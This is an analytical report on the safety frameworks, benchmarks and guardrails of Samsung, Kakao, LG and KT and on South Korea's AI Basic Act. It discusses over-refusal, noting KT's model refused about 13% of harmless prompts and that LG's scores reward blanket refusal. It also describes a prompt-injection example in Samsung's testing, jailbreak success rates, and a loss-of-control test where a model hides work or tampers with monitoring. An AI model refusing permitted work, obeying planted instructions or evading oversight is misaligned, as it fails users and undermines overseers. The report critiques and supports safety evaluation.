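In a trial of the text items, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe). LG's EXAONE 3.5 averaged 3.90, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 averaged 3.87, a model from the French company Mistral averaged 3.79, and Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 3.30. The first three did not differ significantly from one another, but all three scored significantly higher than Llama. An AI judge makes it affordable to score thousands of answers, but it can make systematic mistakes, such as giving high marks to a refusal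 when a careful, informative answer would have been safer.

AssurAI is a good test of whether a model behaves acceptably towards Korean users, but it is much less useful for setting a threshold for severe risks. Its weapons category covers text that encourages people to make, modify or smuggle weapons illegally. A model can score badly there by writing text that encourages bomb-making but contains no usable instructions. Another model might refuse every question in the test and still be able to help a skilled attacker who gets around its refusals. To find that out, testers would have to measure how much help the model can give when it doesn't refuse.

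Lim and colleagues use "loss of human agency and autonomy", one of the 35 risks, to describe people who stop thinking critically because they rely on AI. This differs from the danger in Naver's framework, despite the similar wording, so a high score doesn't show that people could keep control of a powerful system.

### The Kanana-2 results

In August 2026 Kakao published AssurAI results for two small open-weight models, with 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters. It compared them with models of similar size from Google and Alibaba. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* gives the overall scores:

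| Kakao's model | Kanana-2 | Google's Gemma | Alibaba's Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

For this comparison, Kakao regrouped the 35 risks into five categories: social risk, sexual content and child protection, crime, violence, and violations of rights. An AI model again judged the answers. Kakao's models ranked first in both size classes, although the smaller one only narrowly beat Gemma.

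Even that narrow lead is probably not due to chance. If each score is the share of 9,560 answers that the judge accepted, the standard error of the difference between 0.70 and 0.68 is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 9,560 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 9,560), or about 0.007, so a lead of 0.02 is about three standard errors. The choice of test and judge is a bigger source of doubt. Kakao helped build the benchmark, ran the tests on its own platform and decided how to group the results. Its developers may also have trained Kanana-2 on material similar to the test, even without using the test itself. A different AI judge could easily change a score by 0.02.

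The absolute scores are less impressive than the ranking. On the same assumption, a score of 0.70 means that the judge rejected about 2,900 of each model's answers, though many of these may have been only mildly unsuitable. Ranking first among small models does not show that a model is safe enough for teenagers to use, and Kakao did not say what score would show that.

Kakao released the models on 28 July and published the results three weeks later. Kim described the tests as an attempt to check open models in advance, so Kakao may have run them before the release. The timing matters because Kakao, like Naver, cannot recall an open-weight model. The company plans to routinely test the safety of all its public models before release, and to extend the tests to agents and models that handle images and sound.

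### Kakao's guardrail models

In May 2025 Kakao also released three guardrail models, which check the text going into or coming out of another AI system. Kakao (2025) describes Kanana Safeguard as a detector of harmful content, such as hate speech, harassment and sexual material. Siren checks for legal problems involving personal data or intellectual property, and Prompt checks for attempts to manipulate an AI system. Anyone may use, change and redistribute all three models, including commercially.

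According to Kakao, Kanana Safeguard had a higher F1 score than leading foreign models on Korean text. The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall (R), the share of harmful texts that are flagged: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If 120 messages are harmful and a filter flags 100 messages, 90 of them correctly, its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is about 0.82. It still misses 30 harmful messages, so a high F1 score alone does not make a filter adequate for very dangerous requests.

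A guardrail works best when the company controls the whole service. Kakao can put one in front of a chatbot in KakaoTalk and update it when people find a way around it. But someone who downloads Kanana-2 can run the model without the guardrail.

The Business Pledge also covers marking AI-generated content. In September 2026, Kakao began adding SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, to videos that users make from photos they exchanged on KakaoTalk.

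### Samsung's AI Safety Framework

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* has a much narrower scope and describes how the company manages the safety of on-device AI, which runs on a phone, television or appliance rather than in a data centre. Its stated aims are to protect privacy, make AI systems reliable and defend them against malicious attacks. Samsung bases the framework on its older ethics principles.

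Part of Samsung's framework covers data and models before testing. Samsung plans what data it needs, monitors the collection, verifies the data and registers it. It then records the details on a data card so that developers can later find out where the data came from. For instance, if a speech recogniser worked badly for older people, the card could help developers discover that the recordings came mostly from young speakers. Samsung keeps similar cards for models and checks each model for fairness, transparency and accountability.

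Every model also goes through a safety evaluation. Samsung uses public benchmarks to measure problems such as toxicity, bias and false statements, and red-teaming to find weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. The process has four phases. As an example, suppose Samsung is developing a phone feature that summarises a user's messages.

1. **Planning.** The evaluators and developers discuss what could go wrong. A stranger might send a message with hidden instructions that make the feature reveal the contents of other messages. The team decides what to test and what resources it needs.
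2. **Analysis and design.** The team assesses the risks, chooses benchmarks and selects other models for comparison. The red team studies the system and designs attacks, such as messages with different kinds of hidden instructions.
3. **Evaluation and testing.** The team runs the benchmarks, and the red team carries out its attacks by hand and automatically, in an environment separate from the live product. The developers receive interim reports and can correct misunderstandings.
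4. **Operation and maintenance.** After the final report, the developers choose a remedy, such as retraining the model or replacing it with a safer one. The evaluators plan another assessment to make sure that the remedy worked.

This is a sensible way to find and repair ordinary faults. The second assessment is particularly valuable because retraining against one attack often leaves a model open to slight variations of it. It is also good that Samsung's developers can replace a model instead of trying to repair it.

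However, the framework does not specify what happens if the model fails again. The text would allow Samsung to delay the feature, remove it or sell the phone with the fault. It is also unclear whether the second assessment must take place before the product goes on sale, since it belongs to the operation and maintenance phase. Comparing a model with others does not replace a limit, because if every comparable model leaks private messages in one attack out of ten, a new model that does the same will look normal.

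### What the framework leaves out

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments required a framework about severe risks, but Samsung's document has no category for biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. It has no threshold and no condition under which Samsung would stop developing or deploying a model. Samsung comes closest to covering these risks in its *AI Ethics Principles*, which lists "generation of dangerous information" among the risks for its AI red team. That phrase could refer to instructions for making a nerve agent or to bad advice about mixing cleaning products.

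Naver's matrix at least included an instruction not to deploy some systems, but under Samsung's framework an outsider could not point to any result that requires the company to hold back a product.

*Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, a page on Samsung's website that the company updated on 26 June 2026, presents the framework as part of how Samsung fulfilled the Seoul AI Business Pledge. The page does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, although the British government lists Samsung Electronics as a signatory.

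The framework seems to fit the Business Pledge much better, since Samsung describes the internal governance, risk evaluation and monitoring that the pledge asked for. But the pledge had no deadline, and Samsung announced the framework at the Paris summit in February 2025, the Commitments' deadline for a framework. Samsung therefore seems to have met that deadline with a document that suits the Business Pledge.

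### Who is in charge at Samsung

The AI Strategy Team runs the framework. It works with other departments to manage the processes for data, models and safety, and updates those processes when laws change. Samsung also has an AI Governance Council, in which the AI Strategy Team works with the research and compliance departments. The council supervises AI development, trains staff and reports important issues to an AI Strategy Committee chaired by the chief executive.

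In an earlier version of Samsung's ethics text, an AI Ethics Council reported to the Sustainable Management Committee, which was part of the board of directors. Samsung's current route may be faster, since the chief executive can order a product team to change its plans immediately, but it is less independent. If the red team found a serious flaw in a new phone's assistant a month before launch, it would reach the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's sales. A board committee would have had more distance from the launch. Directors may still hear about such cases in other ways, but they no longer appear in Samsung's published description of the process.

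Samsung also points to a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It says its home appliance division was the first in Korea to receive one, in 2023. The Korea Standards Association awards the certificate after examining how an organisation handles security, fairness, transparency and quality from planning to disposal. This provides an outside check, which the framework and the council do not. But the certificate covers the division that makes refrigerators and washing machines, not Samsung's phones or its AI research. The standard also sets no limit on what a model may do, so an organisation can follow it well and still produce a model with a dangerous ability.

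### Whether small models justify a small framework

The best defence of Samsung's approach is that models on phones are too small to cause a catastrophe. Memory strictly limits their size. At four bits (half a byte) per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 1.5 gigabytes, which a good phone can handle. A model with 500 billion parameters, like the one Naver was developing in 2026, would need about 250 gigabytes. A phone model also has to answer quickly without draining the battery. It is therefore likely to be far weaker than the frontier models that the Commitments cover, and tests for privacy leaks and biased answers are more useful to its users than tests of whether it can help with weapons.

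This defence is convincing for the models inside Samsung's devices today, but Samsung also builds larger ones. In November 2024, three months before announcing the framework, it presented its second-generation Gauss models in three sizes. It designed the smallest, Compact, to run on devices and the largest, Supreme, for more demanding work. Samsung's programmers also use a coding assistant that runs on Gauss. A framework for on-device AI does not clearly apply to these uses, though some of its procedures would suit them well.

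There is no good evidence that any version of Gauss is a frontier model or comes close to the best American or Chinese models, so the Commitments may not yet require Samsung to test for severe risks.

But a company with weak models can easily set a threshold. Samsung could have promised to add safeguards and have outsiders test them before training or deploying any model able to give a beginner real help with a biological weapon, and to abandon the model if the safeguards failed. This promise would have placed almost no burden on Samsung in 2025 if its models were as limited as the defence assumes. It would also have applied to the larger versions of Gauss and to any bigger model Samsung builds later.

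## LG and KT: risk lists and safety scores, 2025 to early 2026

LG AI Research has no separate safety framework for frontier AI. It describes its safety work in annual accountability reports. The third, *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025*, came out on 19 February 2026. The main parts of that work are a review of every research project, a list of 226 risks and a benchmark that tests models against the list. In 2025, the telecom company KT published a list of 11 risks and its own test results. Both companies measure how safely their models answer questions, but neither has published a threshold for withholding a model.

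### LG's ethical impact assessment

In 2024, after a two-year pilot, LG AI Research began applying its AI Ethical Impact Assessment to every project, as it explains in *[AI Accountability Report on AI Ethics EP.2] Responsible AI*. The assessment has five stages. Suppose a team is developing a model that helps doctors find tumours in lung scans.

1. The team answers a survey about the project, which gives a first idea of the risks.
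2. It describes specific risks. The model might miss tumours in young patients, for instance, because most of the scans came from older people.
3. It chooses remedies, such as collecting more scans of young patients.
4. It ranks the remedies on a four-level scale from "highest priority" to "optional", and gives each one a deadline and a person in charge.
5. When the project ends, LG checks whether the team has carried out each remedy and records the result.

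The last two stages are the most useful, because a team can't simply note a problem and move on.

In 2024 the assessment turned up 229 risks in more than 70 projects. Data accounted for 46% of them, mainly because of copyright and sensitive personal data. In 2025 it turned up 219 risks in about 60 projects, or about 3.7 per project, compared with at most 3.3 the year before. LG AI Research gives the 2025 results as percentages, from which it is possible to work out the numbers of risks:

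| Kind of risk, 2025 | Risks found | Remedies carried out | Share carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 112 | 85.5% |
| System | 40 | 31 | 77.5% |
| Model | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Stakeholders | 20 | 14 | 70.0% |
| Total | 219 | 180 | 82.2% |

The most common data problem was data that did not represent the people or situations the model was meant for (19% of all risks). Copyright and poor data preparation followed, at 13% each. Most system risks were about unclear responsibilities, which rose from 8% to 14% of all risks as LG took on more projects with outside partners. That leaves only about nine risks for the rest of the system category, which includes misuse by users. The model risks were mainly about open-source licences and model results that are hard to explain.

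These are ordinary problems for a research laboratory, and LG is right to look for them. But a team could complete all five stages without anyone testing whether its model can help with a cyberattack.

The share of remedies carried out hardly changed from 81% in 2024. LG attributes the unfinished ones mostly to postponed projects and work it moved to a later phase. This is a good explanation if the product had not yet reached users. However, LG breaks down the results by kind of risk, not by priority, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 39 unfinished remedies had top priority. The five stages also do not require a team to finish a top-priority remedy before release.

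LG planned to reorganise the assessment in 2026 to depend more on a project's risk and impact, partly in response to the AI Basic Act and the EU's AI Act. This seems sensible, since a model that millions of people can download needs much closer review than an internal tool.

### A mandatory check on training data

LG has gone furthest with the legal risks of training data. Its AI agent EXAONE Nexus traces a dataset from its web address through links and papers to the original sources, then grades the legal risk on a seven-level scale. Lawyers make the final decision. Nexus checked 2,852 datasets whose licences appeared to allow commercial use and found that only 605 (21%) could be used to train commercial AI. LG reports that Nexus traced sources correctly 81% of the time, compared with 64% for human lawyers.

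*LG AI연구원, AI 학습 데이터 저작권 분석 기술로 국가지식재산위원장상* (황, 2026) reports that by November 2026, every model LG AI Research develops had to go through Nexus. So far, this check protects LG from lawsuits over copyright and personal data. LG could use the same arrangement for severe risks, with a mandatory test of each model and experts who decide on the result.

### Who is responsible at LG

In 2025 LG AI Research set up an AI Safety Task Force with specialists in ethics, policy, model research, guardrails and service planning. The ethics staff set the standards, the researchers turn them into technical measures, and the service managers report problems from the user's point of view. The task force also develops the list of 226 risks. An AI Ethics Office coordinates this work, and an AI Ethics Committee of LG AI Research executives makes the final decisions.

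This arrangement puts people who can change the model in the same group as those who judge it. That probably makes repairs faster, but it makes the judges less independent. As at Samsung, executives who also want the company's models to succeed make the final decision.

LG AI Research also assesses products for an AI ethics certificate from the IEEE, an international engineering association. It assessed the first AI product to receive the certificate, a home hub made by LG Electronics. The IEEE wrote the criteria, but an assessor from outside the LG group would have made the result more convincing.

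### The list of 226 risks

LG calls its risk taxonomy the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy (K-AUT). LG developed it because existing taxonomies, most of them Western, often miss matters that are sensitive in Korea.

| Domain | Risks | Main basis | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal human values | 55 | UN declarations and human rights covenants | Incitement to violence, encouragement of self-harm, violations of privacy |
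| Social safety | 75 | Research, international guidelines and national laws | Misinformation, religious conflict, help with crime |
| Korean sensitivity | 60 | South Korea's constitution and laws, established history | Distorted history, relations with North Korea, conflict between generations |
| Future risk | 36 | Research on emerging technology | Loss of control over AI, ways around safety mechanisms, collusion between AI agents |

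Each risk has five criteria, and an answer that violates any of them counts as inappropriate. One of the Korean risks is discrimination against people who have fled North Korea. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) gives an example in which a user claims that these people were never citizens and asks how the law should treat them differently. One criterion rules out any answer that denies or distorts their legal status, so a model that starts explaining how to classify them fails, even if it meets the other four criteria. A good answer would correct the user, because the constitution gives these people the same right to equality as other citizens.

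The rule is quite strict. A model with an independent 2% chance of violating each of the five criteria would fail about 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵). Specific criteria also make judgments easier to repeat than a general question about whether an answer is harmful.

But the rule treats all failures alike, so an answer that misstates the history of a disputed island counts as much as one that helps a criminal. Some of the Korean risks are also more a matter of law than of danger, such as propaganda that violates the National Security Act, South Korea's law against activities that support the North. K-AUT is therefore a good checklist for a public chatbot in Korea, but it is less suitable for deciding which models are too dangerous to release, because that decision depends on a few very serious harms.

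LG designed the Korean domain so that other countries could replace it with their own. The Asia Business Daily reported that Peggy Hicks, a director at the UN human rights office, praised this combination of universal rights and local context at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The approach fills a gap, as do Naver's Korean datasets and Kakao's AssurAI.

### The KGC-SAFETY benchmark

LG tests its models against K-AUT with the Korean Global Civic Safety Benchmark (KGC-SAFETY), which has ten items for each of the 226 risks, or 2,260 in total. Of each ten, four are plain questions, two are attempts to get around the model's safeguards, two are longer conversations, and two test the model in several languages. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini uses the criteria to classify each answer as safe or unsafe, and the score is the percentage of answers classified as safe.

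LG published these results for K-EXAONE, which it released in January 2026, and for other open-weight models. All the models ran in reasoning mode, working through a problem before answering.

| Model | Universal values | Social safety | Korean sensitivity | Future risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | 97.5 | 96.9 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 96.1 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 94.6 | 96.9 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 92.5 |
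| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 71.0 | 62.5 | 73.0 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.5 | 54.7 | 66.2 |
| LG's EXAONE 4.0 | 63.6 | 57.2 | 60.7 | 46.7 | 58.0 |

K-EXAONE gave about 88 unsafe answers and OpenAI's model about 170. The two tied on social safety, and almost 60% of K-EXAONE's overall lead came from the Korean questions, as one would expect from a model that LG trained with Korean society in mind.

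LG's EXAONE 4.0, from July 2025, scored 58.0, and its successor scored 96.1 six months later. A large part of the improvement probably came from red teaming. LG staff and outside specialists attacked the models in six languages, using the K-AUT risk list as a guide. LG added the new kinds of risk they found to the list, then trained its models to refuse the harmful requests or answer them safely.

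This is a good way to repair a model, but it makes the benchmark a poor independent check. LG wrote the list of 226 risks, collected training data aimed at them and then wrote a test of the same risks. Even if no test question appeared in the training data, K-EXAONE had been trained for this test and its competitors had not. In its accountability report, LG calls the result "independent validation", which is inaccurate because LG designed and ran the test itself.

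An outside test suggests that the improvement was real but smaller. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful prompts that other researchers developed, EXAONE 4.0 scored 62.8 and K-EXAONE scored 89.9. OpenAI's model, which K-EXAONE had beaten on LG's benchmark, scored 98.2, so K-EXAONE gave more than five times as many unsafe answers.

K-EXAONE's KGC-SAFETY score also depends on whether reasoning is switched on. With reasoning off, which makes the model faster and cheaper, it scored 88.4, or about 262 unsafe answers, three times as many as in reasoning mode. The accountability report gives only the higher, reasoning-mode score.

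A total score can hide a serious weakness because each risk has only ten of the 2,260 questions. A model could fail all ten questions about loss of control and still score 99.6 out of 100. Reporting each result separately would be better for severe risks.

The score also does not penalize excessive caution. The criteria describe what an answer must not do, so a model that refused every question would probably score close to 100 despite being useless.

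### Testing answers and testing dangerous capabilities

Like AssurAI, KGC-SAFETY grades a model's answers. A frontier safety framework also needs to establish how much the model could help someone who got past its refusals, and what the model could do on its own.

To measure how dangerous a model is, testers first have to get it to answer as fully as it can. They might use a version without safety training and give it the technical problems a weapon-maker would have to solve. They could also compare beginners who have the model's help with beginners who have only a search engine. If the model makes a large difference, the developer needs strong safeguards even if the public version behaves well, but a few careless answers matter much less if the model makes no difference.

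LG includes loss of control among its future risks, and testing for it also requires more than checking a model's answers. A model asked whether an AI system should resist being switched off can reply that people should stay in charge, yet act differently when it has a long task to finish. In a more informative test, testers would give the model a job in a simulated computer network, tell it partway through to stop, and watch whether it hides its work or tampers with the monitoring. They would also want to know whether it had the skill to succeed.

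Tests of a model's answers and tests of its dangerous capabilities are both necessary. A chatbot that encourages self-harm is dangerous even without special capabilities, and testing its answers is the right way to find that problem. LG's pledge in Seoul did not require tests of dangerous capabilities. But LG now describes K-EXAONE 2.0 as a "frontier-scale" model, and the case for such tests gets stronger as its models improve.

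### An outside test of weapons and terrorism

The best outside evidence on LG's models comes from *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study by the American company Scale AI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute. It tested 14 models on 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety. The tasks cover four areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats (389), political violence (370), crime (382) and leaks of sensitive information (94). Each harmful request has a similarly worded harmless counterpart to help identify models that refuse too much.

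For each task, experts wrote up to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful answer would contain. Each question has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much the information would help someone cause harm. The risk score for an answer is the total weight of the harmful content it contains, divided by the total possible weight. A refusal scores zero.

Suppose a task's three questions are whether the answer names a dangerous material (weight 1), explains how to get it (weight 2) and explains how to use it in an attack (weight 3). An answer that does only the first two has a risk score of (1 + 2) / 6, or 50%. This method suits severe risks better than K-AUT's rule because critical instructions count for more than a general remark.

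K-EXAONE was in the group with notably higher risk, along with Naver's HyperCLOVA X, Kakao's Kanana 2, DeepSeek V3.2 and others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was in the middle. Lee and colleagues advise some caution about the ranking of the Korean models because the red-teamers refined their prompts against American models.

The researchers also wrote many of the tasks in two versions, one set in the United States and one in South Korea, and translated both. Most models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English. The setting affected K-EXAONE most, lowering its risk score by 12 points when the same kind of request concerned Korean places and institutions. Lee and colleagues found this somewhat surprising in a Korean model. LG's training on Korean risks may have made the model more careful about Korea in particular. If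 so, a good score on Korean questions is weak evidence of how the model will treat a request about a target abroad.

ROK-FORTRESS comes closer to measuring dangerous help than KGC-SAFETY does, but it still grades answers and not what a model knows.

### Newer scores, up to November 2026

On 31 July 2026 LG released K-EXAONE 2.0, which has 750 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the first version (권 and 서, 2026, *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개*). The model's page, LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, gives its results on both benchmarks:

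| Model | KGC-SAFETY | ROK-FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 99.8 | 89.5 |
| K-EXAONE | 96.1 | 60.9 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.5 | 92.0 | 86.1 |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.1 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.8 | 47.6 |

LG does not define the ROK-FORTRESS scale on that page. In the original paper a lower score is safer, but LG AI Research presents a higher score as better, so the company has probably reversed the scale.

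The first K-EXAONE scored 35 points lower on ROK-FORTRESS than on KGC-SAFETY, LG's own benchmark. DeepSeek's model, which LG did not train, had the same gap, so part of the difference must come from ROK-FORTRESS's subjects and harder prompts, not just from any training LG did for KGC-SAFETY. The results suggest that a model can score 96 on KGC-SAFETY and still often give harmful answers about weapons, terrorism and crime. Readers could not have learned this from LG's February 2026 accountability report alone.

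K-EXAONE 2.0 did much better on the outside test. LG may have made the model more careful in general, or it may have trained it on similar requests, since Scale AI had published a set of ROK-FORTRESS tasks. Testing the model on questions LG had never seen would help settle this. KGC-SAFETY is now of little use for measuring progress, because K-EXAONE 2.0 failed only four or five of its 2,260 items.

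In November 2026 LG offered developers free access to another version, K-EXAONE 2.5. It reported that the model's combined score on 24 measures had risen by more than 70% in eight weeks, with strong results in automating office work, searching the web and writing software. These skills make an AI agent more useful, but they also matter most if it acts against its user's wishes. *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상* (황, 2026) lists several capability scores but no safety score. LG aims to complete its next model by January 2027.

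### What a score means for an open-weight model

K-EXAONE and K-EXAONE 2.0 are open-weight models, so a safety score describes only the version that LG released. Anyone with enough computing power can train the model further and change how it responds. LG's own results show how much training can matter, with safe answers on KGC-SAFETY rising from 58% to 96% between two generations of its models. Training can also make a model less safe, and removing a model's refusals is usually much easier than building a new model.

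Users had downloaded LG's EXAONE series more than 8.8 million times by December 2025, and developers had made more than 300 new models from it, according to LG AI Research's *[LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics EP.2] Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust*. Most of these developers presumably had harmless aims, such as better performance in a particular industry. But even retraining with a harmless aim can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and LG's score does not cover any of these new models.

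K-EXAONE's licence offers less protection against misuse than it used to. LG's own licence for the first K-EXAONE allowed people to modify the model but banned illegal and harmful uses, and LG could end the agreement if a user broke the rules. LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without such bans, though it still tells users on the model's page not to engage in malicious activities. LG has given up a legal tool that could have worked against a careless company, although a determined criminal would have ignored either licence.

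The size of K-EXAONE 2.0 is a partial safeguard. LG's instructions for running it specify 16 Nvidia H200 chips, far more than individuals typically own, but a company, a state or a well-funded criminal group could still rent them.

Before releasing a model like this, LG most needs to know what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. If it could do nothing very dangerous, LG can responsibly publish it and treat the KGC-SAFETY score as useful information for ordinary users. If it could give real help with a biological weapon, a score of 99.8 would not justify releasing it, because the people most likely to misuse the model would also be the ones most likely to retrain it.

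### KT's 11 risks

KT signed only the Business Pledge in Seoul, like LG. Its Responsible AI Center described the company's approach in KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025), which covers a risk taxonomy, a set of tests and tools for reducing the risks. The taxonomy has three domains:

- content safety: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness
- social and economic risks: political and religious neutrality, AI that claims to have feelings or consciousness, and advice on sensitive specialist matters
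- legal and rights-related risks: privacy, illegal or unethical behaviour, copyright, and weaponization

Weaponization covers guns, cyberattacks, sabotage of infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. KT refers to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which treats catastrophic risks separately from everyday ones and sets thresholds for them. KT also covers catastrophic risks but did not adopt the thresholds, and it placed weapons of mass destruction in the same domain as copyright.

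KT rates the harm in an answer from 0 (safe) to 3. This improves on a pass-or-fail rating because a company can deal with the worst answers first. But the scale applies to one answer at a time and does not define when a whole model has become too dangerous.

### How KT tests its models

KT uses three tests. The harmlessness test gives the model harmful prompts and counts the safe answers. The helpfulness test uses harmless prompts that sound risky and counts how often the model answers them properly. The red-teaming test uses about 30,000 prompts, 95% of them in Korean, to try to get around the model's safeguards, and counts how many succeed.

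Several people rate each answer in the first two tests. KT checks their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement: κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If raters agree on 95% of answers but would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.15 / 0.20, or 0.75. KT requires a kappa of roughly 0.75 and repeats the evaluation if the raters fall below it. Two AI judges and KT's own experts then review the results. This process is more careful than LG's for KGC-SAFETY, which relies on one AI judge.

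KT compared its model Mi:dm 2.0 Base, which has 11.5 billion parameters, with two versions of LG's EXAONE 3.5 and with Meta's Llama 3.1:

| Model | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Proper answers to harmless prompts | Successful attacks (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT's Mi:dm 2.0 Base | 92.4% | 86.9% | 36.7% |
| LG's EXAONE 3.5, 32B | 88.6% | 100% | 40.2% |
| LG's EXAONE 3.5, 7.8B | 81.5% | 100% | 49.2% |
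| Meta's Llama 3.1, 8B | 73.5% | 100% | 41.8% |

KT's model was the safest in this comparison, but it was also the only one that refused harmless requests. It refused about 13% of them overall and 21% in the content-safety domain, a problem LG's benchmark would not have revealed. KT describes this as a trade-off that it still has to improve. A refusal could do harm when, for example, someone asks how to support a friend after a suicide attempt.

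The difference between the first and last columns is even more important. Mi:dm gave unsafe answers to fewer than 8% of ordinary harmful prompts, but more than a third of deliberate attacks on the same model succeeded. A safety score therefore means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried to break the model. For severe risks, the result under attack is the better guide, because someone who wants to build a weapon will keep trying after a refusal.

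KT's published tables combine the results within each domain. Attacks in the legal and rights-related domain succeeded 40.8% of the time, but the tables don't show whether weapons prompts succeeded more or less often than copyright prompts.

KT's ranking also depends on who wrote the test. The larger EXAONE model beat KT's Mi:dm on two public Korean benchmarks, by 87.5 to 83.6 on the first and by 90.0 to 81.4 on KoBBQ, the test of social bias that Naver also used. That EXAONE model had an advantage because it is almost three times the size of Mi:dm, which beat the smaller EXAONE on both benchmarks. Still, KT and LG each ranked first on their own safety tests, so a customer choosing between them would do better to look at tests that neither company designed.

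KT also disputed the first public benchmark's answer key, which marks some neutral replies as wrong. If those replies count as safe, Mi:dm's score rises to 97.6%. The objection is reasonable, but KT recalculated the score only for its own model, so the new figure does not affect the comparison with other models.

### KT's guardrail tool

KT uses the taxonomy in tools for each stage of development. One tool removes personal information and abusive language from training data. Another lets developers run the safety tests themselves while developing a model. After launch, a guardrail called SafetyGuard checks what users type and what the model replies.

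SafetyGuard's most useful feature is that it can stop a reply midway. Chatbots usually display text as they produce it, so a filter that checks only finished answers may act after the user has seen the harmful part. KT trained its filter on partial answers that grow by 100 characters at a time. A second version rates the severity of each content-safety risk separately, so a service for children can block milder material than one for adults.

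KT compared the first version with Kakao's Kanana Safeguard on two Korean datasets. KT's filter had F1 scores of 98.4 and 97.8, against 93.5 and 80.2 for Kakao's. When the filters had to judge partial answers, KT's scores stayed almost the same, while Kakao's fell to 90.4 and 73.9. KT's filter is probably better for live chat, but the size of its lead is uncertain because KT labelled the data using its own taxonomy. KT has released this version openly, so other developers can test it on their own data.

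SafetyGuard blocks an answer when its severity reaches a certain level. KT could set a similar threshold for a whole model, for instance by delaying its release if more than a stated share of attacks about weapons succeeded. KT's technical report contains no such rule, and KT did not announce one after a result of 36.7%.

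## The AI Basic Act and whom its safety duties reach, 2026

Samsung, Kakao, LG and KT have not publicly set any test result that would oblige them to withhold a model, and South Korea's AI Basic Act does not set one for them. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties for the most powerful AI apply only above a very high level of training compute, and the government believed at the time that no model in the world met the conditions. In practice, the four main companies have to deal with the Act's other duties, which concern telling users about AI and managing AI that affects sensitive decisions, such as hiring.

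### The Act and the rules beneath it

The official English text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) places the main duties in Articles 31 to 35.

| Articles | What they apply to | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Generative AI and high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that a product uses AI, and label AI-generated content |
| 32 | High-performance AI, which depends partly on training compute | Identify, assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, and report to the ministry |
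| 33 to 35 | High-impact AI, which depends on what people use it for | Check whether a system qualifies, manage its risks, explain its results and keep people in charge |

Lee (2026) points out in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that one system can be subject to both sets of safety duties. An example would be an extremely large model that chooses treatments for hospital patients.

The Act leaves most details to lower-level rules. The president signed the enforcement decree, which contains the compute threshold, on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. The science ministry is also preparing two notices on how companies must carry out their duties. It published drafts of the notice on high-impact AI in March and the notice on high-performance AI in July. Neither was final on 29 October, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지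 규제?* (2026). Companies have therefore spent most of 2026 under duties whose detailed instructions were still in draft. The ministry has also issued guidelines, but the attorney Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that these only interpret the law and are not binding.

### The three conditions for high-performance AI

Article 32 applies only to AI that meets three conditions at once. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) lists them:

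- The total compute used in training was at least 10²⁶ FLOPs.
- The AI uses the most advanced technology.
- It could cause serious harm on a large scale to people's lives, safety and basic rights.

BSA is a software industry group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM but none of the Korean developers. Some summaries of the Act, such as the law firm Cooley's, mention only the compute condition. The other two conditions matter because a company whose model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOPs could still argue that Article 32 does not apply to it.

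A model could stop meeting the condition about advanced technology when competitors release better models, a weakness shared by the definition of frontier AI in the Seoul Commitments. The condition about risk is somewhat circular, since a company has to assess its model's risks to find out whether it has a duty to assess them.

In September 2026, *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (윤, 2026) compared the Act with a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI undergo outside evaluation and safety checks each time it reaches certain levels of capability. Both add safety measures once AI crosses a threshold, but the Korean threshold depends first on compute, and a developer that crosses it assesses its own model.

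### Total operations, not operations per second

Lee mistakenly describes the threshold as 10²⁶ floating-point operations per second, which is a unit of chip speed. The threshold in the decree is for the total number of operations used in training, however long they took. The two measures are easy to confuse because their abbreviations are almost the same.

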